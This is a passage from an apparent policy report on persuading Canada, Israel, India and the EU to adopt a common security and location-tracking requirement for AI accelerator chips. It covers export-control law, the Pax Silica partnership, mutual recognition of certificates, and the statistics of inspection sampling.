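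The EU is very unlikely to start a trade dispute with the United States over a start-up's accelerators. It didn't use its Anti-Coercion Instrument during the tariff dispute of 2025, or in January 2026 when President Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland. A dispute over ASML is more likely, since the Dutch government has already called the MATCH Act's reach over the company unacceptable. If Congress passes that Act and a chip security duty together, European governments may treat them as a single grievance. American officials should therefore present the chip security duty separately from the MATCH Act.

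### What would persuade European governments

Europe has good reason to distrust functions that the United States controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its latest AI models for all foreign nationals, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The EU appeared among the members of the US-led Pax Silica partnership that same month. The order restricted software, but a European minister could easily imagine a similar one for chips. Brussels would probably value a ban on remote shutdown in the common rule more than any assurance from a chip company.

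The EU's bargaining position is weak. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* attributes this to fragmented industrial policy, with 27 governments competing for factories and research centres. ASML gives the Netherlands leverage, but the Dutch are more likely to use it for ASML than for VSORA. The United States could also approach each of the three countries that have designers separately. That might be quicker, but it would annoy the Commission, whose help the United States needs for the common list.

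Public procurement is the EU's best way to act without new legislation. JUPITER, its largest supercomputer, runs mostly on about 24,000 Nvidia chips, with SiPearl's processors planned for a smaller part. The EU has also planned up to five AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If the tenders required location checks, the condition would apply mainly to Nvidia, which already has a tool for such checks. European designers would also know what they needed to offer to compete.

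Subsidies could carry the same condition. The 2023 Chips Act aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production from around 10% to 20% by 2030 and, according to Elcano, mobilised more than €43 billion. The Commission consulted on a second Chips Act in late 2025 and has been preparing it since. Debate has mostly been about investment, supply shortages and demand for European chips, so the new act cannot be counted on to introduce tracking. But it could require designers that receive grants to include a security mechanism in their next chip, and the existing DARE grants could do the same for later phases.

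A certificate that both European and American authorities accepted would appeal to designers. Axelera could show it to a hospital in Munich as evidence that no foreign government can switch off the hospital's chips, and to BIS when it wanted to sell its Europa chip in Riyadh. The hospital would want the keys and location records kept in Europe, while BIS would want enough access to confirm that the chips hadn't moved. A European authority could probably satisfy both by running a server that reported only missing chips to BIS.

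## Securing the requirement in Canada, Israel and India

Britain and the European Union have their own chip start-ups and export lists that cover the fastest chips. Canada has only proposed such a list, and its best-known accelerator designers have moved to the United States or joined an American company. American companies own the largest design teams in Israel, though at least one independent Israeli company sells chips for data centres. India has many chip engineers, but no Indian data-centre accelerator appears to be on sale yet.

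### What happened to Canada's designers

Ljubisa Bajic founded Tenstorrent in Toronto in 2016. The company moved its headquarters to Santa Clara, California, in November 2023, and *Tenstorrent quietly relocates to the U.S. as AI chip race heats up* (Hemmadi, 2024) revealed the move a year later. Shareholders in the Canadian company effectively swapped their shares for equity in a new Delaware company, Tenstorrent Holdings. The Canadian business then moved its registration from federal law to British Columbia's, which doesn't require any directors to live in Canada. Tenstorrent later said an investor had needed the move to the U.S. (Hemmadi, 2024, *Tenstorrent says U.S. move was investor-driven part of US$693M fundraise*).

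Tenstorrent still employs about 200 people in Toronto (Soltys 2026, *Did Canada lose its AI chip champions?*), roughly a sixth of its staff of 1,150. It raised $1.5 billion in October 2026 after takeover talks with Intel and Qualcomm (Dina 2026, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks*).

Bajic left and helped found Taalas, also in Toronto, which builds an AI model directly into a chip's circuits. Scott (2026) reports in *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas* that AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy the company, subject to regulatory approval. By November, Soltys counted it as sold. Taalas claims it can produce a new chip in two months. If each chip needed its own certificate, regulators could struggle to keep up, so it would make more sense to certify a security block that Taalas reused in every chip.

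The third company, Untether AI, sold accelerators for running trained models. It advertised 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second for its last chip, a TPP of 16,000. In 2025 AMD hired Untether's team without taking over its products, and Untether stopped supporting them. If those chips had needed a location check, nobody would have been left to run the server that checked locations or fix the firmware. A common rule should require a designer to transfer its chip records, and any keys needed to check the chips' replies, to a regulator or another company if it closes.

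*America loves Canadian chips* (Scott, 2026) lists several more Canadian chip companies that foreign buyers have acquired or that have moved their legal home. No independent Canadian company of any size now seems to sell data-centre accelerators. Canada still matters because engineers design chips there and accelerators pass through it.

### Whose law applies to Tenstorrent

Tenstorrent would be American under a rule based on headquarters or ultimate parent, and Canadian under one based on where the company began or where some of its engineers work. It has an interest in both classifications, since it has lobbied Ottawa for "sovereign AI" contracts, as Soltys notes.

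US law is the practical way to apply a chip security requirement to Tenstorrent. TSMC makes the company's Blackhole chip in Taiwan, and the chip is subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rule if it meets the 3A090 thresholds. BIS can also question Tenstorrent's managers in California and fine the company there, which it can't easily do to a designer in Seoul. If Congress passed the Chip Security Act, BIS wouldn't need Canada's help to bind Tenstorrent.

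Canadian export law would still apply to the Toronto office, because it depends on what leaves Canada and not on who owns the company. If Canada had listed Blackhole's successor, the British Columbia company would need a Canadian permit for its Toronto engineers to send the chip's layout to TSMC, and Ottawa could attach a condition to that permit. But Canada doesn't require permits for such exports to the United States. The engineers could therefore send the file to colleagues in Santa Clara, who could send it to Taiwan under US rules, and Ottawa would have no permit to attach the condition to.

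That gap does little harm while American rules are at least as strict as Canada's. But if Canada required a security mechanism and the United States didn't, any company with an American office could easily avoid the Canadian condition.

### Selling a chip and licensing a design

Tenstorrent sells cards and servers, but it also licenses its designs to companies that build their own chips, including Samsung and LG. For the cards it sells, Tenstorrent chooses the chip, writes the firmware and can put a protected key in the silicon. Customers that license a processor core, one of the repeated units that do the arithmetic, make most of these decisions themselves.

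The licensor may not know whether the finished chip will be controlled. Tenstorrent advertised 664 trillion 8-bit operations per second for a Blackhole card with 120 active cores, or about 5.5 trillion per core, so each core adds about 44 to a chip's TPP. A customer that puts 20 of these cores in a television chip gets a TPP under 900. At the same speed per core, 109 cores would exceed the American threshold of 4,800, and 136 would exceed the 6,000 threshold in the British and European lists.

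The duty to secure a chip should fall on the company that decides its final design and sells it. If LG built a data-centre accelerator from Tenstorrent's cores, LG would have to secure it, and Korea would be the government to approach. Tenstorrent could still supply the part that stores the key, and its contract could require the customer to use that part in chips above the threshold. Such a contract would be weaker than a law, because enforcing it would depend on Tenstorrent's willingness to sue a customer.

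Licensing a chip design is also an export of technology, even when no chip crosses a border. When Toronto engineers send core designs to Seoul, Canadian law may require a permit, but only if the technology is specially designed for a listed chip. A general-purpose core that could go into a television might not need one.

Tenstorrent also publishes its software as open source. A customer could easily remove a location check from that software, so the check would have to run in firmware that the chip accepts only if Tenstorrent has signed it. The firmware could still be open source, because publishing its code doesn't require publishing the signing key.

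### What Canadian export law covers

Under the Export and Import Permits Act, Canada's cabinet lists sensitive goods and technology, and the foreign minister issues permits for them. The minister can attach conditions, so a permit could require a chip security mechanism. Most changes to the list follow the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar regimes automatically. Canada puts controls it adopts outside those regimes in a separate part of the list, Group 5.

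Canada's 2024 national controls on advanced chips did not include AI accelerators. Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to exporters No. 1129* (2024) lists quantum computers, chips that work at extremely low temperatures, some etching machines and microscopes, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, the type used in the newest manufacturing processes. The transistor control might cover some of the data that a designer sends to a 2-nanometre foundry, but it applies regardless of how fast the chip is.

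The Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2026), proposed in April, would fill the gap by adding chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, computers that contain them, and the technology for developing or producing them. The draft uses the European threshold and has no density test. Canada does not appear to have issued a final order by early December.

A small difference in thresholds can determine whether a Tenstorrent product is controlled. The 120-core Blackhole card has a TPP of about 5,300, which is above the American threshold but below the proposed Canadian one. The company has also advertised a 140-core version at 774 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of about 6,200, and that version would need a Canadian permit. The draft uses the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, so a manufacturer could keep a borderline chip off the list by advertising a lower speed.

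Canada can act fairly quickly. It published its previous set of national controls as a proposal on 21 December 2024, according to the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2025), and they took effect 125 days later, which would meet even a 150-day deadline for allies. But the accelerator proposal had already been pending for 224 days on 5 December 2026, so Canada will not necessarily act that quickly again.

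The Canadian government expects only 15 permit applications in the first year for all the new items combined, rising to 22 a year by the tenth. It assumes that Canada makes hardly any of these items. Baker McKenzie's *Canada updates guide to export controls and proposes expanded export controls* points out that no general permit would cover routine sales, so companies would generally need an individual permit for each destination outside the United States. With so few applications, officials would have time to check each exporter's security mechanism.

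None of this would cover a Canadian chip sold in Canada. A proposed Canadian AI law, which dealt with AI systems rather than chips, lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Ottawa could most easily cover domestic sales by attaching conditions to its funding. It has promised C$2 billion for AI computing and could require recipients to account for their accelerators, whoever designed them.

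### The open border with the United States

US exporters need no licence for most goods they send to Canada, and Canadian exporters usually need none for goods they send to the United States. To stop buyers from avoiding US export controls by going through Canada, Canadian law has long had a catch-all control on American goods. Item 5400 of Justice Canada's *Export Control List* (2011) covers US-origin goods and technology not listed elsewhere, unless they have been substantially changed outside the United States.

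Item 5400 is probably of little use for catching diverted accelerators. Most Nvidia chips come from factories in Taiwan, so Canadian customs may not regard them as US-origin goods. Guidance that Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada had published by 2006 also let exporters use a general permit for most destinations, with individual permits for a few such as Iran and North Korea. If those terms still apply, a reseller in Ontario could send American-made chips to Malaysia without applying to Ottawa, though it would still need a US licence.

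The April 2026 proposal would work better because it applies to any listed chip that leaves Canada, wherever it came from. One of its stated purposes is to keep Canada from becoming a transit point for companies evading other countries' laws.

The Chip Security Act would suit this open border poorly. Its June text exempts chips in the United States but not in Canada, so an accelerator in Windsor would need a security mechanism while one across the river in Detroit would not. If timed replies are accurate to about 32 kilometres at best, a location check couldn't tell the two cities apart. Once Canada had its own accelerator controls, Washington could extend the exemption to Canadian data centres and concentrate on chips leaving either country. That would enlarge the area in which nobody tracks chips, which is a risk because smugglers have bought many of their chips inside the United States.

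### Why Ottawa might agree

Of the three governments, Canada's has the strongest commercial reason to match American rules. During consultations on the 2026 proposal, some Canadian organisations warned that US firms might be unable to export to Canada if Canadian controls fell behind American ones. The government repeated this argument in its own analysis and said it expected as many as 40 countries to adopt similar controls. The United States also buys most of Canada's exports.

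Canada's reservations concern dependence on the United States. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026) describes a plan with Germany to "reduce strategic technology dependencies". A permanent American record of the chips in Canadian government data centres would fit poorly with that plan. But few Canadian chip designers remain to lobby against the rule, and AI minister Evan Solomon told BetaKit that he wants companies like Tenstorrent to keep hiring in Canada. Ottawa could probably accept a requirement if a Canadian body ran the checks on public systems.

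### American and independent design teams in Israel

American companies own most of Israel's large chip design teams. Nvidia, for example, bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020 and employs thousands of people in Israel. But many of the Israeli companies listed as AI chip designers don't make data-centre accelerators.

| Owner or designer | Product | Data-centre accelerator? |
|---|---|---|
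| Nvidia | Network chips and switches from the former Mellanox | No, they connect accelerators |
| Intel (Habana) | Gaudi 3 | Yes, with a TPP of about 29,000 |
| Amazon (Annapurna) | Trainium | Yes, for Amazon's own data centres |
| NextSilicon | Maverick-2 | Yes, mainly for scientific computing |
| Hailo | Hailo-8 | No, a chip for cameras and other devices, with a TPP of 208 |
| NeuReality | NR1 | No, it manages data for other companies' accelerators |

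The American parent companies can take responsibility for the first three. If BIS required a location check in Gaudi, it would write to Intel in California, and Intel would tell its engineers in Israel to build one. Israel would not need a new law. But ownership can change, and Intel has been selling stakes in parts of its business.

NextSilicon is the independent company that most clearly belongs under the requirement. Its Maverick-2 chip rearranges its circuits to suit the program it is running, and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States has tested it. NextSilicon markets the chip mostly for scientific simulation, which often uses 64-bit numbers. It doesn't seem to advertise a peak speed from which to calculate TPP. At 64 bits, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with only 75 trillion operations per second. BIS should ask NextSilicon for the chip's peak rate at every bit length, since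 the highest resulting TPP determines the tier.

NeuReality is harder to classify. Its NR1 replaces the ordinary processor that feeds data to accelerators, and customers pair it with accelerators from companies such as Qualcomm. The requirement would apply to those accelerators. NR1 could serve as part of the mechanism by passing on the accelerators' signed replies, but it would not need tracking itself.

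### Israeli export law and American pressure

In Israel, the economy ministry licenses dual-use exports for civilian use under a 2006 order, and the defence ministry handles those for military use under the Defense Export Control Law of 2007. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but copies its dual-use list. Because that list has no entry equivalent to 3A090, Israel doesn't appear to control accelerators as such. It could add them by amending the 2006 order and then attach conditions to the licences.

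This would cover Israeli exports and transfers of listed technology, including the file that NextSilicon sends to TSMC. It would not cover later sales inside Israel unless the licence for that file included a condition on every chip, as in the British case. The government could also use Israel's innovation law, which requires companies that take research grants from the Israel Innovation Authority to get its approval before they move know-how or manufacturing abroad. The authority could require a security mechanism as a term of future grants.

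The 2007 law came out of disputes with Washington over military exports to China. In 2000 the United States pressed Israel to cancel the sale of Phalcon airborne radar systems to China, and in 2005 it suspended some military cooperation over Israeli work on China's Harpy drones. Israel set up a new export-control agency and passed the law about two years later. In one respect this is a better precedent for a chip rule than the Dutch case, because Israel created a new agency and a new law instead of just extending a list. But Washington was objecting to Israeli weapons already promised to China, and nobody has publicly accused NextSilicon of anything similar.

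### What Israel would want in return

American chip rules have repeatedly put Israel just outside the closest group of allies. The AI Diffusion Rule left it out of the 18 countries with the freest access. BIS also left it out of the December 2024 equipment exemptions and of automatic authorised status under the foundry rule.

Israel's access to accelerators depends on an exemption that BIS could remove by regulation. Like Saudi Arabia, Israel is in country group D:4, and the 2023 chip rule exempted it only because it is also in A:6. Israel appears to depend on the same exemption now that BIS has restored the earlier country groups.

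If Israel listed accelerators and required a mechanism, BIS could therefore treat Israeli designers like Korean or British ones under the foundry rule and promise to keep the exemption. Israel lacks this now, and Washington would give up almost nothing by offering it. NextSilicon would gain more from easier dealings with TSMC than it would spend on an inventory. The Israeli government is buying thousands of Nvidia chips for a national supercomputer, so secure access would matter more to it than anything NextSilicon sells.

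Israel may object most to sharing location data, because its defence and intelligence agencies will not want a foreign government to know where their accelerators are. Some will probably refuse any outside check. An exemption for military sites, with an Israeli official vouching for the chips, would resolve these objections. Other governments would then ask for the same exemption, and it would have to be narrow enough that a commercial data centre couldn't use it.

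### Indian designers and their target dates

India has one of the world's largest chip design workforces, perhaps a fifth of the total, but most of these engineers work for foreign companies. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm have large teams there, and Tenstorrent has an office in Bangalore. As in Israel, BIS can deal with these companies through their American headquarters.

Most of India's own accelerators are still only planned. In January 2025 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would have its own GPU in three to five years. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a state agency, is the main public developer. Its more advanced project, a processor called AUM, is a general-purpose chip for supercomputers, which the June text of the Chip Security Act would exclude.

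Krutrim, which belongs to the founder of the ride-hailing company Ola, announced in 2024 that it would release an AI chip called Bodhi 1 in 2026 and a more powerful successor in 2028. Untether AI, which it named as a partner, has since closed. No Krutrim chip appears to be on sale. Agrani Labs, founded by former Intel and AMD engineers, is at an earlier stage of developing a data-centre GPU. Netrasemi in Kerala designs chips for cameras and other devices, which the requirement need not cover.

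None of these companies can have an advanced chip made in India. The first large commercial plant, which Tata is building in Gujarat with Taiwan's PSMC, will start with 28-nanometre and older processes. Indian designers will have to have their advanced chips made by TSMC or Samsung, and those chips will be subject to the EAR if they meet the 3A090 thresholds.

The late dates for C-DAC's and Agrani's first chips help a common rule, because both could still build in a protected key for little extra money. FuriosaAI, by contrast, already has thousands of chips in use. If talks with India lasted until 2029, that opportunity would probably be gone.

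### What Indian law could do

India controls dual-use exports through the SCOMET list (Special Chemicals, Organisms, Materials, Equipment and Technologies). The Directorate General of Foreign Trade publishes the list and issues licences under the Foreign Trade Act of 1992. Its Category 8 follows the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, in 2018. China has blocked India from joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

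India's export control list, SCOMET, doesn't appear to have an entry for AI accelerators. The government could add one by notification, and it can act overnight, as it did when it restricted exports of most white rice in July 2023. The list also covers technology, so a licence to send a design to TSMC could carry a condition. A general authorisation already eases some transfers from Indian subsidiaries to their foreign parents, and the government would need to decide whether that authorisation should cover accelerator designs.

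India has an unusually good legal basis for regulating domestic sales. The Bureau of Indian Standards Act of 2016 lets the government make a standard compulsory for reasons that include national security. Since April 2025 India has used its compulsory registration scheme to require hardware and firmware security tests of surveillance cameras. It could apply the same scheme to accelerators, including Nvidia's, without the new Act that Britain would need.

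The Indian government would have to write a suitable standard and find laboratories that could test for compliance. It would also face opposition from foreign companies. In August 2023 India announced that importers of laptops and servers would need licences, then delayed and softened the rule after the industry and the US government protested. The US would be asking India to adopt a kind of hardware rule that the US has opposed before.

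Resale, rather than chip design, is a good reason to want Indian rules soon. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped more than 1,000 Dell servers with advanced Nvidia chips to Russia. An entry for accelerators in SCOMET, India's export control list, would have given Indian customs its own ground for stopping the servers.

### Why India might resist

Indian officials remember American controls mainly as restrictions imposed on India. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell the Indian Institute of Science a Cray supercomputer. India responded by setting up C-DAC in 1988, and the agency finished its own machine, PARAM 8000, in 1991. The United States did let India have a smaller Cray for weather forecasting, with safeguards on who could use it and for what. That arrangement was close to a chip security requirement, and Indians still cite the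 episode as a reason to build their own computers. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, the United States restricted many Indian laboratories and companies.

India also avoids alliances, buys Russian arms and oil, and prefers not to depend on any one power. A remote shutdown function would confirm India's worst suspicions about American hardware. The June text of the Chip Security Act doesn't prohibit such a function, so India would almost certainly want a written ban.

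Cost is another objection. The IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about $1.2 billion, has offered researchers and start-ups access to some 38,000 GPUs for about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. Checking machines in a few large data centres would add little to that price. Inspecting small clusters in hundreds of universities every year would add more, so India would probably prefer operator records or timed replies.

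India joined the US-led Pax Silica partnership on 20 February 2026. The founding members had left it out two months earlier, which the Indian opposition treated as a diplomatic failure. India joined to get technology and foreign investment in its chip factories, and because China's limits on rare-earth exports had shown how exposed it was. It also helped that India and the United States had agreed on the outline of a trade deal earlier that month, after the United States had imposed 50% tariffs on many Indian goods. Their joint statement promised more trade in GPUs. India has not agreed to track chips, and it would probably expect something further in return for doing so.

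### Comparing the three

| Country | Whom US corporate ties can bind | What needs domestic law | What Washington might offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Tenstorrent, Taalas | Exports from Canada, future independent designers | An exemption for chips in Canadian data centres |
| Israel | Nvidia's, Intel's and Amazon's teams | NextSilicon's licences and domestic sales | Equal treatment for its designers and a lasting exemption from chip licensing |
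| India | The Indian teams of American companies | C-DAC, Krutrim, Agrani, and resale of imported servers | Assured GPU supply, Indian control of the records and a ban on remote shutdown |

Canada could be covered first, since BIS can already reach its main designers in California and Ottawa has drafted most of the export control it needs. Israel needs a fairly small change to an existing order, which would mostly affect one company. India would have to be offered the most, although its designers supply the least today. Leaving India until last would neglect the resale problem and miss the chance to influence the first Indian chips, though current sales alone might justify the delay.

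Relying on corporate ties carries a risk even in Canada. The Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act lets the attorney general forbid companies in Canada to obey foreign laws, and an order under it covers American sanctions on Cuba. In 1997 Walmart's Canadian stores stopped selling Cuban-made pyjamas to comply with US law, then resumed after the Canadian government began to investigate. Ottawa is unlikely to object as strongly to a tracking requirement for accelerators. But Washington could turn a government that already wants matching controls into an opponent if it gave orders to Toronto engineers through their American parent company without talking to Ottawa.

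## Negotiating an agreement among the governments

An agreement would let the Canadian, South Korean or British government settle the terms with the United States before anyone imposed rules on its engineers. It could also cover shipments that no single ally can easily track, such as a British-designed chip sent directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. The United States and the seven jurisdictions that have designers would need to join. The agreement would be much stronger if it also included Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, and some of the countries that buy them.

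The agreement would be plurilateral, meaning one among a limited group of willing states. The governments could negotiate it in a body they already belong to or in a new one.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, keep a list of arms and a list of dual-use goods and technology. The dual-use list has nine categories, with electronics in the third and computers in the fourth, and the American export control numbers 3A090 and 4A090 follow the same scheme. Technical experts discuss proposed changes during the year, and the members adopt them at a December meeting only if all agree. Each state then writes the changes into its own law and decides its own licence applications. Members tell one another about some of the licences they refuse, but one member may still approve a sale that another has refused.

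The list rates computers by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, a measure suited to weather forecasting and weapons simulation. An accelerator that handles only 8-bit and 16-bit numbers scores zero, however powerful it is. Members would have to add a metric like TPP, and Russia, which is itself a target of chip controls, could block the change. The membership is also a poor fit, because Israel, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia do not belong.

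Like-minded members have got around the Russian veto by taking a text on which the experts largely agree and adopting it in their national lists without waiting for the December meeting, as several did for quantum computers in 2024. This is quick, but nobody keeps the national versions the same. For example, the American threshold for accelerators is already lower than the British and European one. A state can also drop its entry later without breaking a promise to the others. Because these are export controls, even identical ones would not cover chips sold domestically, and none of them requires a chip to have a security mechanism.

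### What CoCom could and couldn't stop

Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), was much stricter. The United States and its allies met in Paris from 1950 to 1994 to restrict sales to communist countries. Any member could veto another's sale of the most sensitive goods to the Soviet bloc. The veto caused resentment, partly because the United States often sought exceptions for its own companies.

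CoCom didn't stop companies from lying about what they were exporting. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union large machine tools for shaping submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The sellers described them as simpler machines that needed no approval. CoCom had no inspectors and learned of the sale from a whistleblower at a trading company.

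A smaller arrangement from the same period is a better precedent for accelerators. In the mid-1980s the United States and Japan agreed on common safeguards for exporting supercomputers. Two governments were enough because their companies made nearly all the world's supercomputers. Buyers in less trusted countries had to limit who used the machine and keep records of its use. The two governments relaxed the rules in the 1990s, when buyers could get similar performance by linking ordinary processors. An agreement on accelerators could become obsolete in the same way.

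### Pax Silica

Pax Silica already includes most of the governments that matter here. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Israel, Singapore and Australia signed its founding declaration in December 2025. *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) describes the text as non-binding. The signatories say they will build trusted networks and data centres, and will encourage partnerships in "strategic stacks" that run from minerals to software and include "compute and semiconductors". The declaration sets no technical requirement for chips and no deadline for governments. The Elcano Royal Institute judges that it neither creates nor dismantles any policy instrument.

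Pax Silica has grown quickly. The European Commission signed the declaration on behalf of the EU on 25 June 2026 (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The National counted 24 members that day, including Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Greece as individual members. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American technology think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August. Canada and Taiwan attended the first summit only as guests, and neither is among the members The National named in June.

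Another 2026 text, the San Francisco Declaration, comes closer to chip security. The seven founding members signed it on 15 November, along with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The EU and Canada didn't sign. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the declaration covers technologies whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage, and calls for stronger enforcement of national policies. Accelerators fit that description, but the reported commitments don't include tracking them. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text creates no treaty-like obligations.

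The ten governments proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience that could draft a common minimum duty for accelerators. That group would have the advantage of including Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates, which buy or resell chips and would have to admit inspectors. But Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said in June that governments shouldn't approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", which would make a hardware duty hard to propose there.

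Pax Silica's practical work on verification has so far concerned cargo. In August the US State Department invited bids for a platform called the Silicon Highway, which would start in Panama and use cryptography to verify shipments. Qualifying cargo would clear customs faster. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) gives a maximum award of $50 million and had not confirmed a winner by mid-November. The platform might show that a crate of accelerators reached the right port, but it would not track them after delivery. Accelerators also mostly travel by air. Bureaucracy Times asks who would see the commercial data and how the scheme would treat companies denied trusted-shipper status. Governments setting up a system of chip certificates would have to answer both questions too.

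Pax Silica also offers foreign chip designers little. Signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*, but foreign companies appear unable to join the consortia that the United States is forming to export AI systems. This helps governments that want to buy Nvidia chips more than those that want to sell their own countries' chips. The most realistic approach is probably to draft the duty in Pax Silica's working group, then open a separate binding agreement to any willing government, including Canada and the EU.

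### Rewarding members through American licensing

The United States can offer members relief from licensing, which is more valuable than help with purchases because so many accelerator sales need an American licence. It has already rewarded countries for matching its controls. In September 2024 BIS restricted exports of quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and a few other items, and created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. The exception lets a company ship one of these items without a licence to a country that BIS has included on a published list as having equivalent controls on that item.

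Japan, Britain and Canada were among the first countries listed for the exception. South Korea wasn't, and within months it added quantum computers and other items to its own controls. Korea had other reasons to act, but the exception gave it a clear goal. The December 2024 equipment exemptions didn't, because their scoring was unpublished.

Extending the exception to accelerators would help buyers more than designers, because it removes the licence requirement for shipments *to* a listed country. Sales to South Korea or Britain usually need no licence anyway. Singapore would gain a great deal because shipments there now need licences, and it could remove that requirement by adopting the common duty. FuriosaAI would benefit more if BIS accepted Korean licences for the company's sales to Saudi Arabia, but the exception wouldn't require BIS to do so.

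The AI Overwatch Act, in the text that Representative Brian Mast offered as an amendment in June 2026, contains a different kind of reward. It mainly restricts chip sales to China, but it would also let "trusted" American operators install accelerators in most other countries without the usual licences, provided the chips stay under the operator's ownership and control. To qualify, an operator would need good physical security and cybersecurity, checks on its customers, and a yearly audit or attestation. It would also have to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and investors from countries such as China could own no more than 10% of the operator.

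Commerce would also have to "consider options" for extending the exemption to certain allied countries. All seven jurisdictions could qualify, but the Act gives Commerce no deadline or criteria. Commerce could use membership of the agreement as the criterion. A British cloud company could then put Fractile chips in a Saudi data centre without applying to BIS.

Two of the standards would need rewriting first. One requires operators to keep half their computing power in the United States. Few British operators could do that, so the rule would have to count all the members' territory together. The other requires Commerce to prefer operators that buy from factories supporting the revival of American chipmaking, which would put chips made by TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in Korea at a disadvantage.

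The exemption would go to operators, so a designer would gain only indirectly, when its customers found its chips easier to install. A government trying to win over its own chip industry would do better to ask for recognition of its licences.

### Which chips, and what they must have

A full treaty would be slow, because it would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate and the EU might need all 27 member states to ratify it. A short executive agreement, in which each government promises to put the same minimum duty into its own law by a set date, would be much faster, but a later US president could easily withdraw from it.

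The parties would first have to choose a threshold. The European threshold, a TPP of 6,000 with no density test, is simple and already law in Britain and the EU, but it leaves out RNGD, Graphcore's Bow and Axelera's Europa, all of which need an American licence for some markets. The American thresholds in 3A090 would cover all three chips, and their designers already have to do the calculation for BIS, which seems reason enough to use them.

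Neither threshold counts memory speed. Mast's text would also cover data-centre chips with memory speeds of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, whatever their TPP. RNGD would meet that test, at about 1,500. But the test could also catch processors that move a lot of data and do little AI arithmetic. The governments could begin with 3A090 and have experts study a memory test.

The agreement could set one standard for everyone or offer a menu of location checks, inspections and inventories. A single standard would prevent any country from attracting customers by offering the weakest option. A menu would let a small company comply now with chips it has already made. The parties could combine the two by allowing inventories for volumes below, say, 5,000 chips a year and requiring a location check in any new design above that.

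The governments would also have to decide whose technology to use. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect an international body to start with an interim standard based on existing technology. They warn that commercial security features often depend so heavily on a manufacturer's other systems that governments can't simply tell rivals to copy them. That is a reason not to adopt Nvidia's method as the common standard. Open-source designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, would be easier for a start-up to use and for a suspicious government to examine.

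### Accepting one another's certificates

Under mutual recognition, each government accepts the others' certification of a chip as equal to its own, so a designer would have its chip tested only once, in its home country. Without mutual recognition, the South Korean designer FuriosaAI might need separate approvals in Seoul, Washington and Brussels for the same chip. The argument against mutual recognition is that every member would depend on the least careful laboratory in the group.

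One model is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which more than 30 countries accept one another's security certificates for computer products. The United States and all seven jurisdictions take part, the EU through its member states. Recognition is automatic only for basic levels of testing or for products with jointly written requirements. A government can insist on its own tests for anything more sensitive. An agreement on accelerators could likewise recognise certificates for location checks and inventories, and let military buyers demand more.

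Under the January 2026 US rule on chip sales to China, a laboratory must test the chips before each shipment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that this laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there. BIS would have to drop these location requirements for chips covered by the agreement.

### Location data and inspections

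BIS would like to hold all the location data itself, and it has a fair argument that combined records would make smuggling easier to detect. If a smuggler bought 50 chips through each of ten resellers in ten countries, each national office would see only a small loss, but an agency with all the records would see 500 missing chips. A shared database would also reveal a copied key if chips with the same identity replied from both Seoul and Dubai.

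Allied governments would prefer to keep the records at home and answer BIS's questions case by case, which protects their data but slows investigations.

The parties could share much less than the full records. Each national body would run its own timing servers and keep the location data to itself, but would give a common register the serial numbers of the chips that had replied and of those that had gone missing. The register would still show the 500 missing chips and the duplicate identity. BIS could test whether a partner reported honestly by arranging with the owner to disconnect a few chips without telling the national body.

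The governments also have to choose between national and joint inspection teams. National inspectors speak the language and have the legal power to enter a building, but they may be lenient with a company their government partly owns. Joint teams are more credible, but few governments would welcome foreigners in a data centre that holds state secrets. The agreement could let another member's inspector accompany the national team at commercial sites, and allow a national official to vouch for military ones.

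The number of chips to test also matters. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests on a small random sample, for example one finished device in 1,000. If a manufacturer has secretly weakened n chips and inspectors test each chip with probability p, then:

Chance of testing at least one weakened chip = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1,000 chips have been weakened and inspectors sample one chip in 1,000, the chance that the sample includes at least one weakened chip is about 63%. With 100 weakened chips, it falls to about 10%. Sampling one in 100 would raise it to 63% again, but FuriosaAI would have to submit about 400 of the 40,000 chips it plans to make in 2027. Low sampling rates therefore suit Nvidia better than a small company, whose chips inspectors would have to test at a higher rate.

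### Changing and enforcing the agreement

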